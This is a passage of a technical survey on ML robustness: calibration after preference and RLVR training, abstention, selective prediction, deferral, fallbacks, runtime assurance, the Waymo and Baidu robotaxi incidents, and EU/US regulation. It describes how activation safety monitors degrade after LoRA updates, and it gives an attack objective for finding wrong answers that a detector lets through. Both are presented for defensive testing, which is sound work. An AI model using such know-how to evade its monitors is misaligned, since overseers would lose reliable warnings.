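|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| Preference optimisation | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

A calibrated model would be wrong in at most 5% of its confident answers, and only the first version meets that standard. The paper's tables give 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the same starting model, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. When Huang and colleagues sampled again, the models repeated the same false answer in about two-thirds of cases, and semantic entropy distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones little better than chance.

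Other studies had similar results for the later stages but not for supervised fine-tuning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one model on the same data in different ways and found that supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while preference optimisation and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), RLVR raised a model's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 88% to above 98% and also increased its calibration error.

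The training objectives suggest why. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the first has a 70% probability of being right given the evidence. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model assigns that answer a probability of exactly 70%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses a similar link between low loss and calibration to explain why models trained only on text prediction are well calibrated about meaning. Under RLVR, a model that gives the first answer with probability q earns an average reward of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This is highest at q = 1, so training pushes confidence to 100% even though the answer is right only 70% of the time.

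*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) adds that a model's sampled answers hardly vary in confidence, so reinforcement learning has few cautious ones to reward. Huang and colleagues reduced confident errors by up to 35% by limiting how far preference optimisation can widen the gaps between logits. Developers should still recheck confidence scores after every update, because in *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), how well a score reflected answer quality could change considerably from one pass over the fine-tuning data to the next.

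Adversarial training made most image classifiers underconfident. Studies of hardened language models focus on attack success, refusals and ability, so it is not known whether these models' confidence also falls.

### When models abstain

A model should sometimes decline a harmless question because it doesn't know the answer or because the question has none. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested whether models do this when questions are unanswerable, underspecified or about unknown facts. Even the best models struggled, and training for step-by-step reasoning improved their answers but made them worse at abstaining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) confirmed that abstention got worse by comparing reasoning models with versions of the same models without this training. *AbstentionBench* found that larger models were no better at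 abstaining, while *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that larger reasoning models tended to be better at it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages guessing, because a wrong answer and an abstention both receive zero reward. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that the obvious remedy, giving abstention a reward c between 0 and 1, often fails because the model learns to abstain every time. It then produces almost no successes to learn from.

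They instead maximise

(1 − c) · log(chance of success) + c · log(1 − chance of error)

Suppose c is 0.8 and the model solves a problem in 20% of attempts. Under the simple reward, always attempting it earns 0.2 on average and always abstaining earns 0.8, so the model stops attempting it. The new objective is highest when the model attempts the problem 25% of the time. The first term falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so the model keeps attempting the problem and can improve.

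On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems and correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points. Assuming the boldest setting never abstained, the cautious one answered about a quarter of the problems and got two-thirds of those right. The caution also carried over to *AbstentionBench*, which covers subjects such as history and medicine. There, a score that penalizes both missed and needless abstentions rose from 0.47 at a bold setting to 0.68 at the most cautious one. The models had at most 4 billion weights, and Arora and colleagues did not test them as coding agents or on other long tasks.

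Training a model to abstain can also make it answer fewer questions without making it better at choosing which ones to answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a model with 3 billion weights, trained to abstain whenever the documents it received did not contain the answer. Correct abstentions rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. It got 52.2% of those attempts right, barely above the original model's 50.3%, so it was not choosing the questions it could answer best. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the trained model, because the benchmark also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge.

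### Monitors that go out of date

Some developers add an activation monitor, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and flags problems such as harmful requests. They train the monitor on activations from one version of the model and may later update the model without changing the monitor. The monitor's inputs can then shift even if users' requests stay the same.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear monitors on two models with about 2 and 7 billion weights, updated the models in twelve ways, and retested the monitors without changing them. Some updates quantised the weights, others used LoRA, which adds small matrices to the model, and one used QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantised model.

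| Update | Median change in AUROC | Monitors that lost 5 points or more | Monitors left below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.2 to −0.6 points | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −3.7 points | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −5.7 points | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantisation is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, and it evidently keeps the activations similar too. Monitors for personal information were the most fragile, with 57% losing at least 5 points, compared with 8% of those that predict refusals. This comparison is not entirely even, because the personal-information monitors started from a lower AUROC and some of the updates specifically retrained how the model handles personal data.

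Fine-tuning usually preserves the information that a monitor needs but changes which directions in the activations encode it. Suppose harmful requests produce activations around (2, 0), harmless ones produce activations around (−2, 0), and the monitor uses only the first coordinate. If fine-tuning rotates the activations by 90 degrees, the groups move to around (0, 2) and (0, −2). They are as far apart as before, but the first coordinate is now about 0 for both, so the monitor can't distinguish them.

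Duan's repair reverses this kind of movement. He ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied it to the new model's activations before passing them to the unchanged monitor. In a smaller test, this repaired all 111 monitors that needed it. The study used only two small models, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

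Duan's updates did not include adversarial training, but Chen and colleagues used LoRA to harden their models against prompt injection. A developer who hardens a model this way should therefore retest its monitors before relying on them.

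## What a system does when its model cannot be trusted

Confidence scores, detectors of unfamiliar inputs and memory checks all produce warnings, but a warning helps only if the system acts on it. The system can withhold its answer, pass the case to a person, mix the doubtful prediction with a safer default, or hand control to a simpler program. All of these require the warning to come in time, and passing the case to a person also requires someone to be free to answer. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless cars sent so many requests for help at once that some cars blocked traffic while waiting.

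### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a system answers only when a confidence score passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve.

Suppose a classifier reads ten road signs and gets eight right. If we rank its answers from most to least confident, the sixth and ninth are wrong. The last column shows what the risk would be if the confidence score had ranked both wrong answers last.

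| Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Selective risk | Risk with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 1 of 6 | 16.7% | 0% |
| 80% | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 90% | 2 of 9 | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| 100% | 2 of 10 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Abstaining more often doesn't always lower the risk. Here, rejecting only the least confident answer raises it from 20% to 22.2%, because that answer was right. Averaging the risk over all ten levels of coverage gives the area under the curve, which is 8.6% for this classifier and 3.1% for a perfect ranking.

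Selective risk also does not reflect how many cases the system leaves for someone else. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) therefore adds generalized risk, the share of all images that the system accepts and gets wrong. In the example, that is 1 in 10 at 60% coverage. The study assigned rejected images to radiologists and did not count them as correct.

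*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) analysed why real classifiers fall short of the perfect ranking. Some inputs are ambiguous, like the worn speed-limit sign. The classifier may also be too weak, or its score may rank wrong answers above right ones. Changes in the data widen the gap further. Temperature scaling does little to close it because it rarely changes the ranking. Scores that use the network's internal features, or that combine several networks, did better.

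Not every use of features helps, however. Gogulapati (*ShiftGuard*, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and looked for the threshold that would accept the most images while provably keeping the risk below 5%. For each candidate threshold, he counted errors on labelled calibration images and calculated an upper limit on the true risk. The limits had to hold for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size at once, with 95% confidence. Even a threshold that lets through no errors must therefore accept at least 171 calibration images before its limit drops to 5%.

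With 1,000 calibration images, the entropy score accepted 84.82% of the test images, and 2.05% of the accepted answers were wrong. A combined score that added distance in feature space accepted 80.61%, with 2.21% wrong. With 250 calibration images, no threshold on the combined score could guarantee the 5% target. The distance measure was very simple, taken to the average features of the predicted class, so this doesn't contradict Rabanser and Papernot's finding about richer methods. The result also comes from a single training run.

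Like the coverage of conformal prediction, this guarantee can fail when the data changes. A deployed system cannot measure its own risk, because nobody supplies the correct labels. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues explain in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) that developers therefore watch for changes in the inputs or predictions instead. A sudden rise in abstentions would be one such change.

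Updating the network can also make a threshold unsuitable. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that pooling predictions from networks with different temperatures can noticeably change the area under the curve, because the networks' confidence scores aren't on a common scale.

### Passing cases to a person

Gogulapati's figures show how much work abstention can create. The entropy score accepted 8,482 of 10,000 test images, of which the classifier had misclassified about 174. It rejected the other 1,518, although the classifier had been wrong on only about 534 of them and right on the remaining 984.

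Suppose human reviewers label the rejected images and get 5% of them wrong. That adds about 76 errors, for a total of 250, or 2.5% of all images, compared with 7.1% for the classifier alone. The rejected images may be hard for people too, and if reviewers get 20% wrong, the overall error rate rises to 4.8%. Deferral reduces errors here as long as reviewers mislabel fewer than 35% of the rejected images, which is the classifier's own error rate on them.

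This calculation assumes that reviewers have time for every case. Suppose ten reviewers each need 30 seconds per case, so together they handle 20 a minute. If 15 cases arrive a minute, the reviewers keep up. If bad weather doubles that to 30, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour a new case has 300 ahead of it and waits 15 minutes. Attacks that raise uncertainty can cause the same kind of surge.

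A developer can cap reviewers' workload by deferring a fixed share of cases to them, but then more errors get through when conditions are bad. Alternatively, reviewers can take the most dangerous cases first. Either way, the system needs a default action for cases that nobody reviews in time, which can often mean within an hour for a hospital scan but means within seconds for a car passing a road sign.

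### Blending in a fallback prediction

Abstaining is all or nothing. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, propose a gradual alternative that needs no retraining of the original network. As an input gets further from the training data, their method relies less on the network's prediction and more on a fallback that the developer has chosen in advance:

p(y∣x) = T · p_model(y∣x) + (1 − T) · p_fallback(y∣x)

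A small second network calculates the trust T, a number between 0 and 1, from the Mahalanobis distance between the input's features and the training average. This network's weights are all positive, which guarantees that trust never rises as the distance grows and that it falls to zero at extreme distances.

Suppose that the model predicts 10 with a variance of 1, the fallback has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, and trust is 0.25. The blended mean is

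0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4

and the blended variance is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0.75 × (10 − 2)² = 15.25

The last term contributes 12 of the 15.25, so the blend is very uncertain mainly because the model's and the fallback's predictions differ, even though each has fairly little uncertainty on its own.

For numerical predictions, TrustMix replaces the blend with a single bell curve that has the same mean and variance. This can mislead a program that acts on the result. In the example, the true blend has one peak near 2 and another near 10, with little in between, but the bell curve gives 7 about ten times the probability density that the true blend does.

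For classification, TrustMix blends logits instead of probabilities. The table shows the expected calibration error in percentage points for a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. "Corrupted" means the heaviest level of the common corruptions.

| Method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.3 | 28.8 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
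| Temperature scaling | 4.1 | 22.5 | 3.4 | 10.1 |
| TrustMix | 3.3 | 19.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Temperature scaling made calibration much worse on corrupted ImageNet images, but TrustMix did not. Hekler and colleagues had found the same problem with temperature scaling in other recent networks. Each method was run only three times, so TrustMix's leads over temperature scaling on corrupted CIFAR-100 images and over no correction on corrupted ImageNet images could both be due to chance.

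The gains on numerical predictions varied more. Ziomek and colleagues measured negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives the true value a higher probability. On corrupted photographs of faces, the median fell from 8.36 for the original network to 1.57 with TrustMix. A simpler method, which widens the network's uncertainty according to the same distance but has no fallback, lowered it to 2.12, so most of the improvement came from using the distance. When a network trained on Amazon reviews predicted scores for reviews on three other sites, TrustMix improved on the simpler method by at most 0.03.

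The quality of its distance score limits how well TrustMix can work. The rank correlation between distance and the original network's error was positive in every task but ranged from 0.49 for face photographs to 0.08 for predictions of a ship's engine power. TrustMix uses only familiar data to learn how quickly to reduce trust, by comparing ordinary examples with slightly unusual ones. Removing the most unusual examples usually harmed it more than removing the same number at random. An attacker who can make a strange image look familiar, as Fort did with the Mahalanobis score, would presumably keep trust high.

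The choice of fallback matters most when the input is very strange. By default, TrustMix uses the average and spread of the network's predictions on its training data. On the faces, this fallback was much better than the network for distant inputs. On ImageNet, the fallback alone was never better than the network, but the blend still beat both. Ziomek and colleagues call the dependence on the fallback their method's main limitation. For a car that can't read a speed limit, the average limit in the training data could be dangerously high outside a school, so a developer might prefer a fallback that favours low speeds.

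### Handing control to a simpler program

Runtime assurance deals directly with a system's actions, which is necessary because even a well-calibrated prediction doesn't determine what a car should do. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, with a simple backup controller that engineers have verified and a monitor that selects which of the two is in control.

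The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. Engineers therefore work out the set of recoverable states, from which the backup can avoid every forbidden state. If the capable controller could take the system out of that set before the next check, the monitor switches immediately.

Take a car that approaches an obstacle at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the backup controller simply brakes. Its brakes take 0.2 seconds to act and then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. Before the next check, the neural network could accelerate the car to 15.3 metres per second, and the car would cover about 1.5 metres. Stopping from that speed takes

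15.3 × 0.2 + 15.3² / (2 × 5) = 26.5 metres

so the monitor has to hand over when the obstacle is 28 metres away. On a wet road where the brakes are half as strong, the distance grows to about 51 metres. A monitor that assumes a dry road would switch too late, so the guarantee is only as good as the assumptions about the brakes.

Returning to normal operation needs a stricter condition than leaving it. If the network regained control as soon as the gap exceeded 28 metres, the car could switch back and forth several times a second. The designers might instead require a gap of 40 metres that lasts for three seconds. The original cause must also be gone. After a memory fault, for example, the system should reload the network's weights before returning control to it.

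The monitor needs reliable measurements too. If it gets the distance to the obstacle from the same network that drives the car, and that network fails to detect a parked lorry, the monitor does not switch controllers. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots, warns that redundant parts may share software, communication links, calibration or power. It also notes that a dependable controller cannot determine whether a goal is right. A car that misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign could keep a safe distance from every obstacle it detects and still drive into a junction without stopping.

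### Slowing down, doing less and stopping

A milder response than full braking is often enough. Halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter, from 22.5 metres to 5.6 in the example, and gives the camera twice as long to read each sign. A system can also stop doing its riskier tasks. A car with an unreliable side camera might stop changing lanes, and a warehouse robot might keep carrying boxes but stop handing objects to people.

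If the system can't continue at all, it should move to a state with the lowest possible remaining risk. For a car, this usually means parking away from traffic. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* explains that no single response is safe for every robot, because stopping at once can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching a person. A two-legged robot that cuts power to its motors falls over, so it may need to sit down first, and a robot arm may have to lower its load before it stops.

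Stopping in place can be dangerous for cars as well. On March 31, 2026, over a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze in Wuhan, some on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune*. The police suspected a system failure. According to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, nobody reported injuries, but videos online showed other vehicles running into some of the stopped cars.

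The main industry standard for automated driving, SAE J3016, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't complete a trip. Smith has argued for years, including in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. In his view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane in a way a human driver would not arguably belongs at level 3, where the system relies on a person as its fallback, rather than at level 4, where the car must be able to reach safety by itself.

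### A fleet that needed help all at once

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo, a robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But a car may first request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and it waits for the reply. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the workers only give advice and don't drive the car.

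Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., the cars sent many more requests for confirmation than usual and replies slowed, so some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

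The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not go on without outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour, as well as stops at dark signals. The company had earlier reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

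Even a small share of long stops caused serious trouble for the city. In its *Reply Comments* (2026), the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) listed 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of one 53-minute call on hold. City records show that crews moved cars themselves in at least four incidents, but Waymo knew of only two. The SFMTA adds that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded.

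Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. This is probably because the cars still had to cross dark junctions to get off the streets.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. The software largely followed its design, and asking for help is a sensible precaution for one car at one broken light. But a safety check on a single car would not have revealed the problem, because the power cut made hundreds of cars uncertain for the same reason. In March 2026, Waymo told city supervisors that it had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That is enough only if few cars need help at the same time.

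Poor management of the queue may have made the delays longer. Smith, who says he is speculating, suspects the industry lacks good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive could then waste replies on cars that have no room to move.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out. In a regional power cut, the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", one of its directors said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This reduces the workers' load by removing a safety check. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the cars can manage without it, but workers probably confirmed some of them, so the number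 doesn't measure how well the cars do alone.

California has also tightened its rules. Companies must now answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and local officials can electronically order cars out of an area, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement*. Both measures need a working connection to the company, and the second also needs one to the cars. Smith points out that if the power cut had also taken down all wireless communication, the cars could not have received any remote help.

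## Combining the techniques into one strategy

Attacks, changed data, unfamiliar inputs and faulty hardware call for different defences, so a system usually needs several. One defence can weaken another, as when adversarial training makes unfamiliar images harder to detect. A single event can also defeat several defences at once, as when the San Francisco power cut disrupted Waymo's cars and overwhelmed the people meant to help them. Developers therefore have to test the combination as well as its parts. Laws and standards are beginning to require some of this, but the EU has postponed its main rules to 2027 and 2028.

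### What each technique covers

In the table, "detects" means a technique gives a warning without correcting the answer. "No effect" includes effects too small to rely on, and "untested" means there is no direct experiment.

| Technique | Attacks | Changed data | Unfamiliar inputs | Faulty hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, usual budget | Protects within the budget | Protects against noise and blur, harms in fog | Harms | Harms (two small networks) |
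| Adversarial training, very small budget | Protects slightly | Protects against many corruptions | No effect or slight harm | Untested |
| Varied data augmentation | No effect | Protects | No effect | Untested |
| Ensembles and calibrated confidence | Detects some | Detects some | Detects some | Untested |
| Conformal prediction | No effect without a safety margin | No effect without weighting | No effect | Untested |
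| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Detects some | Detects some | Detects | Untested |
| Training with faults and capped signals | No effect | Untested | Untested | Protects |
| Error-correcting memory and checksums | No effect | No effect | No effect | Protects |
| Backup controller or human reviewer | Protects after a warning | Protects after a warning | Protects after a warning | Protects after a warning |

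The backup is the only technique that protects against every kind of failure, but it takes over only after another technique raises a warning. Most of those warnings come from confidence scores and detectors, which an attacker who knows about them can often evade.

Each row describes a technique on its own, but a technique may perform differently when combined with others. ReAct, for example, detected unfamiliar images well on an ordinary ResNet-50 but failed almost completely on one trained with a newer recipe. It therefore makes sense to harden the model first, then choose a detector and set its threshold on the hardened model.

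### Why the layers cannot be multiplied

Suppose a classifier misreads 10% of road signs, a detector catches 80% of the misreadings, and a fallback safely handles 95% of those caught. It is tempting to multiply the three failure rates, 10% × 20% × 5%, and conclude that only 0.1% of signs cause trouble. But the fallback never sees the errors that the detector misses. Out of 1,000 signs, the classifier misreads 100, the detector catches 80 of these and the fallback handles 76. That leaves 24, or 2.4%. In general,

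unhandled errors = e × (1 − c × h)

where e is the classifier's error rate, c the share of errors that the detector catches, and h the share of caught errors that the fallback handles. Twenty of the 24 remaining errors come from the detector, so even a perfect fallback would only reduce the total to 2%.

The three numbers must also come from the same conditions. An attack that fools the classifier may also fool the detector, especially if both use the same features. If the detector catches only 10% of the errors, the fallback handles 9.5 of every 100 errors, and 9.05% of all signs remain unhandled, nearly four times as many as before. An attack would normally raise the error rate too, and if the classifier misread half the signs, about 45% of all signs would go unhandled.

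Layers can fail together even without an attacker. Rain makes signs harder to read and lengthens a car's braking distance. Even if the classifier and detector worked as well as in dry weather, a fallback that could handle only half of the caught errors on a wet road would leave errors on 6% of signs unhandled.

Adding a second detector helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Two detectors that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4% if their failures were unrelated. But if the second misses 70% of the errors that got past the first, together they miss 14%. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes a broader form of the problem, in which separately verified parts fail as a system because they rely on incompatible assumptions.

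Failures overlap less when the layers use different information. A digital map of speed limits is unaffected by stickers and fog, although it may be out of date. The developer still has to measure how often the map and the camera are wrong at the same time.

False alarms can cause more errors. Suppose the detector also flags 5% of the 900 signs that the classifier read correctly, raising 45 false alarms along with 80 correct ones. If the fallback gets 5% of the false alarms wrong, it adds about two errors and brings the total error rate to 2.6%.

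A detector can cause more errors than it prevents when the classifier is very accurate. If the classifier misread one sign in 1,000, the same detector and fallback would on average prevent 0.76 errors per 1,000 signs and cause 2.5. Using them could still be worthwhile if the new errors were much milder, such as slowing down unnecessarily instead of missing a stop sign.

### Testing the whole system

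A joint test should include an attack on the classifier and the detector together. One way is to search for

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) + w · min(0, S(x + δ) − λ)

The first term rewards a wrong answer. The second is zero when the detector's score S reaches its threshold λ, and negative when the detector would raise an alarm. The search therefore favours wrong answers that the detector accepts. The tester should try several values of the weight w, and can use a gradient-free method like Square Attack if part of the system has no useful gradient. In another test, the tester should try to trigger so many alarms on ordinary inputs that the reviewers fall behind.

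Some researchers have tested models against two problems at once. Li and colleagues attacked models on shifted images, and Tsai and colleagues attacked a small network's inputs and weights at the same time. Both groups measured the model's answers, so a developer would still have to find out what the rest of the system does with them.

Hardware faults and changed data need to be tested together because each can worsen the other's effect on accuracy. Suppose accuracy is 95% on clear images, 85% in fog and 93% with a few damaged weights. If the two effects added up, accuracy with both would be 83%. It could be much lower, because fog may shrink the gap between the two highest logits from 3 to 1, and a weight error that narrows the gap by 1.5 would then change the answer.

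There are too many combinations to test them all, since even ten conditions give 45 pairs and 120 triples. A draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) requires testers to measure each kind of change separately where possible, and then to test "meaningful combinations". Obvious candidates are conditions that tend to occur together, such as darkness and rain, and attacks in bad weather, because an attacker can wait for fog.

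The final measure should be the harm that remains after the fallback has acted. A detector that catches 90% of errors but takes three seconds is useless to a car that must react within two seconds, and one that catches 80% in a tenth of a second would be much better. The test therefore has to include delays and the reviewers' workload and mistakes.

Developers should repeat these tests whenever they retrain the model, since even a LoRA update weakened many of Duan's activation monitors. The tester has to run the attack again on the new model rather than only reuse the old attack images, which exploit the old model's weaknesses.

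Moving a network to a different chip may alter the number format or the order of calculations, so ISO's draft recommends checking afterwards that the network still meets its original thresholds. Testing before release cannot cover every situation, so Naveed and colleagues, who reviewed 136 studies, describe monitoring during use as an extension of testing.

### Recalculating risk while the system runs

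Dynamic safety assurance uses live measurements to keep updating an estimate of how safe the system is. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, apply it to a simulated platoon, in which automated cars closely follow a vehicle with a human driver. Their method works as follows:

1. A neural network reads a traffic sign, such as a speed limit.
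2. A statistical monitor called SafeML measures how far the image lies from the training data, separately for red, green and blue.
3. SafeML also draws many random samples from the training data. The p-value for a colour is the share of samples that lie at least as far from the training data as the new image does.
4. If the lowest of the three p-values is 1% or less, SafeML marks the sign reading as unreliable.
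5. A Bayesian network combines this result with the car's speed, its distance from the next vehicle and the quality of its sensors, and estimates which of six states the system is in.
6. The car carries on, slows down, brakes hard or switches to a simpler form of cruise control, depending on the state.

The paper's formula for step 4 requires only one colour to deviate, but one sentence in the paper requires all three. Under the formula, checking three colours can also raise the number of false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of familiar images, the three together flag between 1% and 3%, depending on how often they flag the same images.

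A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. Each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes, called its parents, and the probability of a complete situation is the product of the matching entries:

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ ∣ parents of V₁) × … × P(Vₙ ∣ parents of Vₙ)

The detector from the earlier example flags 80 misread signs and 45 correctly read ones, so a flagged sign has a 64% chance of being misread, compared with 2.3% for an unflagged sign. The car can scale its response to these probabilities, whereas earlier methods such as conditional safety certificates relied on yes-or-no conditions.

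The estimates can be wrong if the designers leave out a dependence. Under the attack that cuts the detector's catch rate to 10%, an unflagged sign has a 9.5% chance of being misread, but the network would still calculate 2.3%. The designers could fix this by adding a variable for attacks, or for fog, with arrows to both the classifier and the detector. They would then need joint tests to get realistic probabilities for it.

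Arshadizadeh and colleagues intend the most serious of the six states to cover both unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. But SafeML would probably miss many small attacks, because changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels barely moves an image away from the training data.

### A spam filter, a medical classifier and a car

The right combination depends on how much harm errors and alarms do. For every 1,000 signs in the earlier example, the detector and fallback prevent about 74 more errors than they cause, and raise 125 alarms. They are worth having if an alarm does less than about 60% as much harm as an error.

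A spam filter might not meet that condition, because checking a doubtful message takes about as long as deleting a piece of spam that got through. For a medical classifier, taking a few minutes of a doctor's time does far less harm than missing a tumour. For a self-driving car, slowing down for a few seconds does far less harm than crashing.

| | Spam filter | Medical image classifier | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
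| Most common trouble | Senders who reword messages to get through | New scanners, hospitals and patient groups | Weather, unfamiliar roads and objects |
| Time to respond | Hours | Often an hour or more | Seconds |
| Fallback | A spam folder that the user can search | A doctor reads the image | Lower speed or a safe stop |
| First priority | Attack tests and frequent retraining | Calibration checks at every new site | Fast warnings and a verified backup controller |

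Adversarial training is easiest to justify for the spam filter, because attacks on it never stop. The filter also changes often, so its developer needs joint tests that run automatically after each update.

Adversarial training may harm more patients than attacks would, because it lowers a medical classifier's accuracy on clean inputs. Someone who wants to alter a scan usually needs access to the hospital's computers, so ordinary security can prevent many attacks without reducing the classifier's accuracy. The hospital should also check how well doctors do on the cases the classifier refers to them, since these are likely to be the hard ones.

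Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign, so a car can't rely on computer security in the same way. It also can't wait for a person to answer, so the developer has to make sure the car can reach safety by itself, even when hundreds of other cars have the same problem. Checks on memory and arithmetic also matter more for a car, because a single wrong result can cause injury before anyone notices it.

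### What the EU's AI Act requires

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission hosts online, contains the Act's main rules on robustness. They apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes uses such as hiring and policing, as well as safety components of many regulated products. These systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve this with redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans.

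High-risk systems must also resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and tampering with training data or pretrained components. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it.

Article 15 therefore covers most of the problems in the coverage table, but it sets no perturbation budget, minimum robust accuracy or maximum rate of unhandled errors. Instead, it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. Until standards fill in the details, a developer can't easily tell how much testing is enough.

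These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but were delayed, partly because standards were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

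The three example systems fall under different rules:

- **Spam filter.** An ordinary one fits none of the high-risk areas that White & Case list, so Article 15 probably doesn't apply to it.
- **Medical classifier.** If it counts as high-risk, the date is August 2, 2028. The Commission may limit some duties where the law on medical devices already gives equal protection, and it has until August 2, 2027 to specify which.
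- **Car.** Article 15 does not apply to vehicles directly. The European Parliament and Council expect the laws on such products to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course".

A developer that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. This exemption could discourage developers from making safety improvements that count as a redesign.

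### American guidance and technical standards

The main American document is the *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards institute. It says a system should be able to "fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". It also calls for monitoring in use, tests of security and resilience, and safety metrics that include how quickly people or systems respond to failures. The companion playbook suggests setting limits on acceptable performance and deciding in advance what to do when a system exceeds them. Together, these recommendations come close to measuring harm after the fallback.

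NIST is revising the framework. On November 9, 2026, it also released *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft guide to attacks and defences that focuses on systems that act as agents. It is accepting comments on the draft until December 18.

*Artificial Intelligence* (DIN SPEC 92005, 2024), from Germany's standards body DIN, covers confidence estimates. It defines the terms and gives guidance and requirements for developing and using methods that measure a model's uncertainty. According to Arshadizadeh and colleagues, it cites SafeML as one of these methods.

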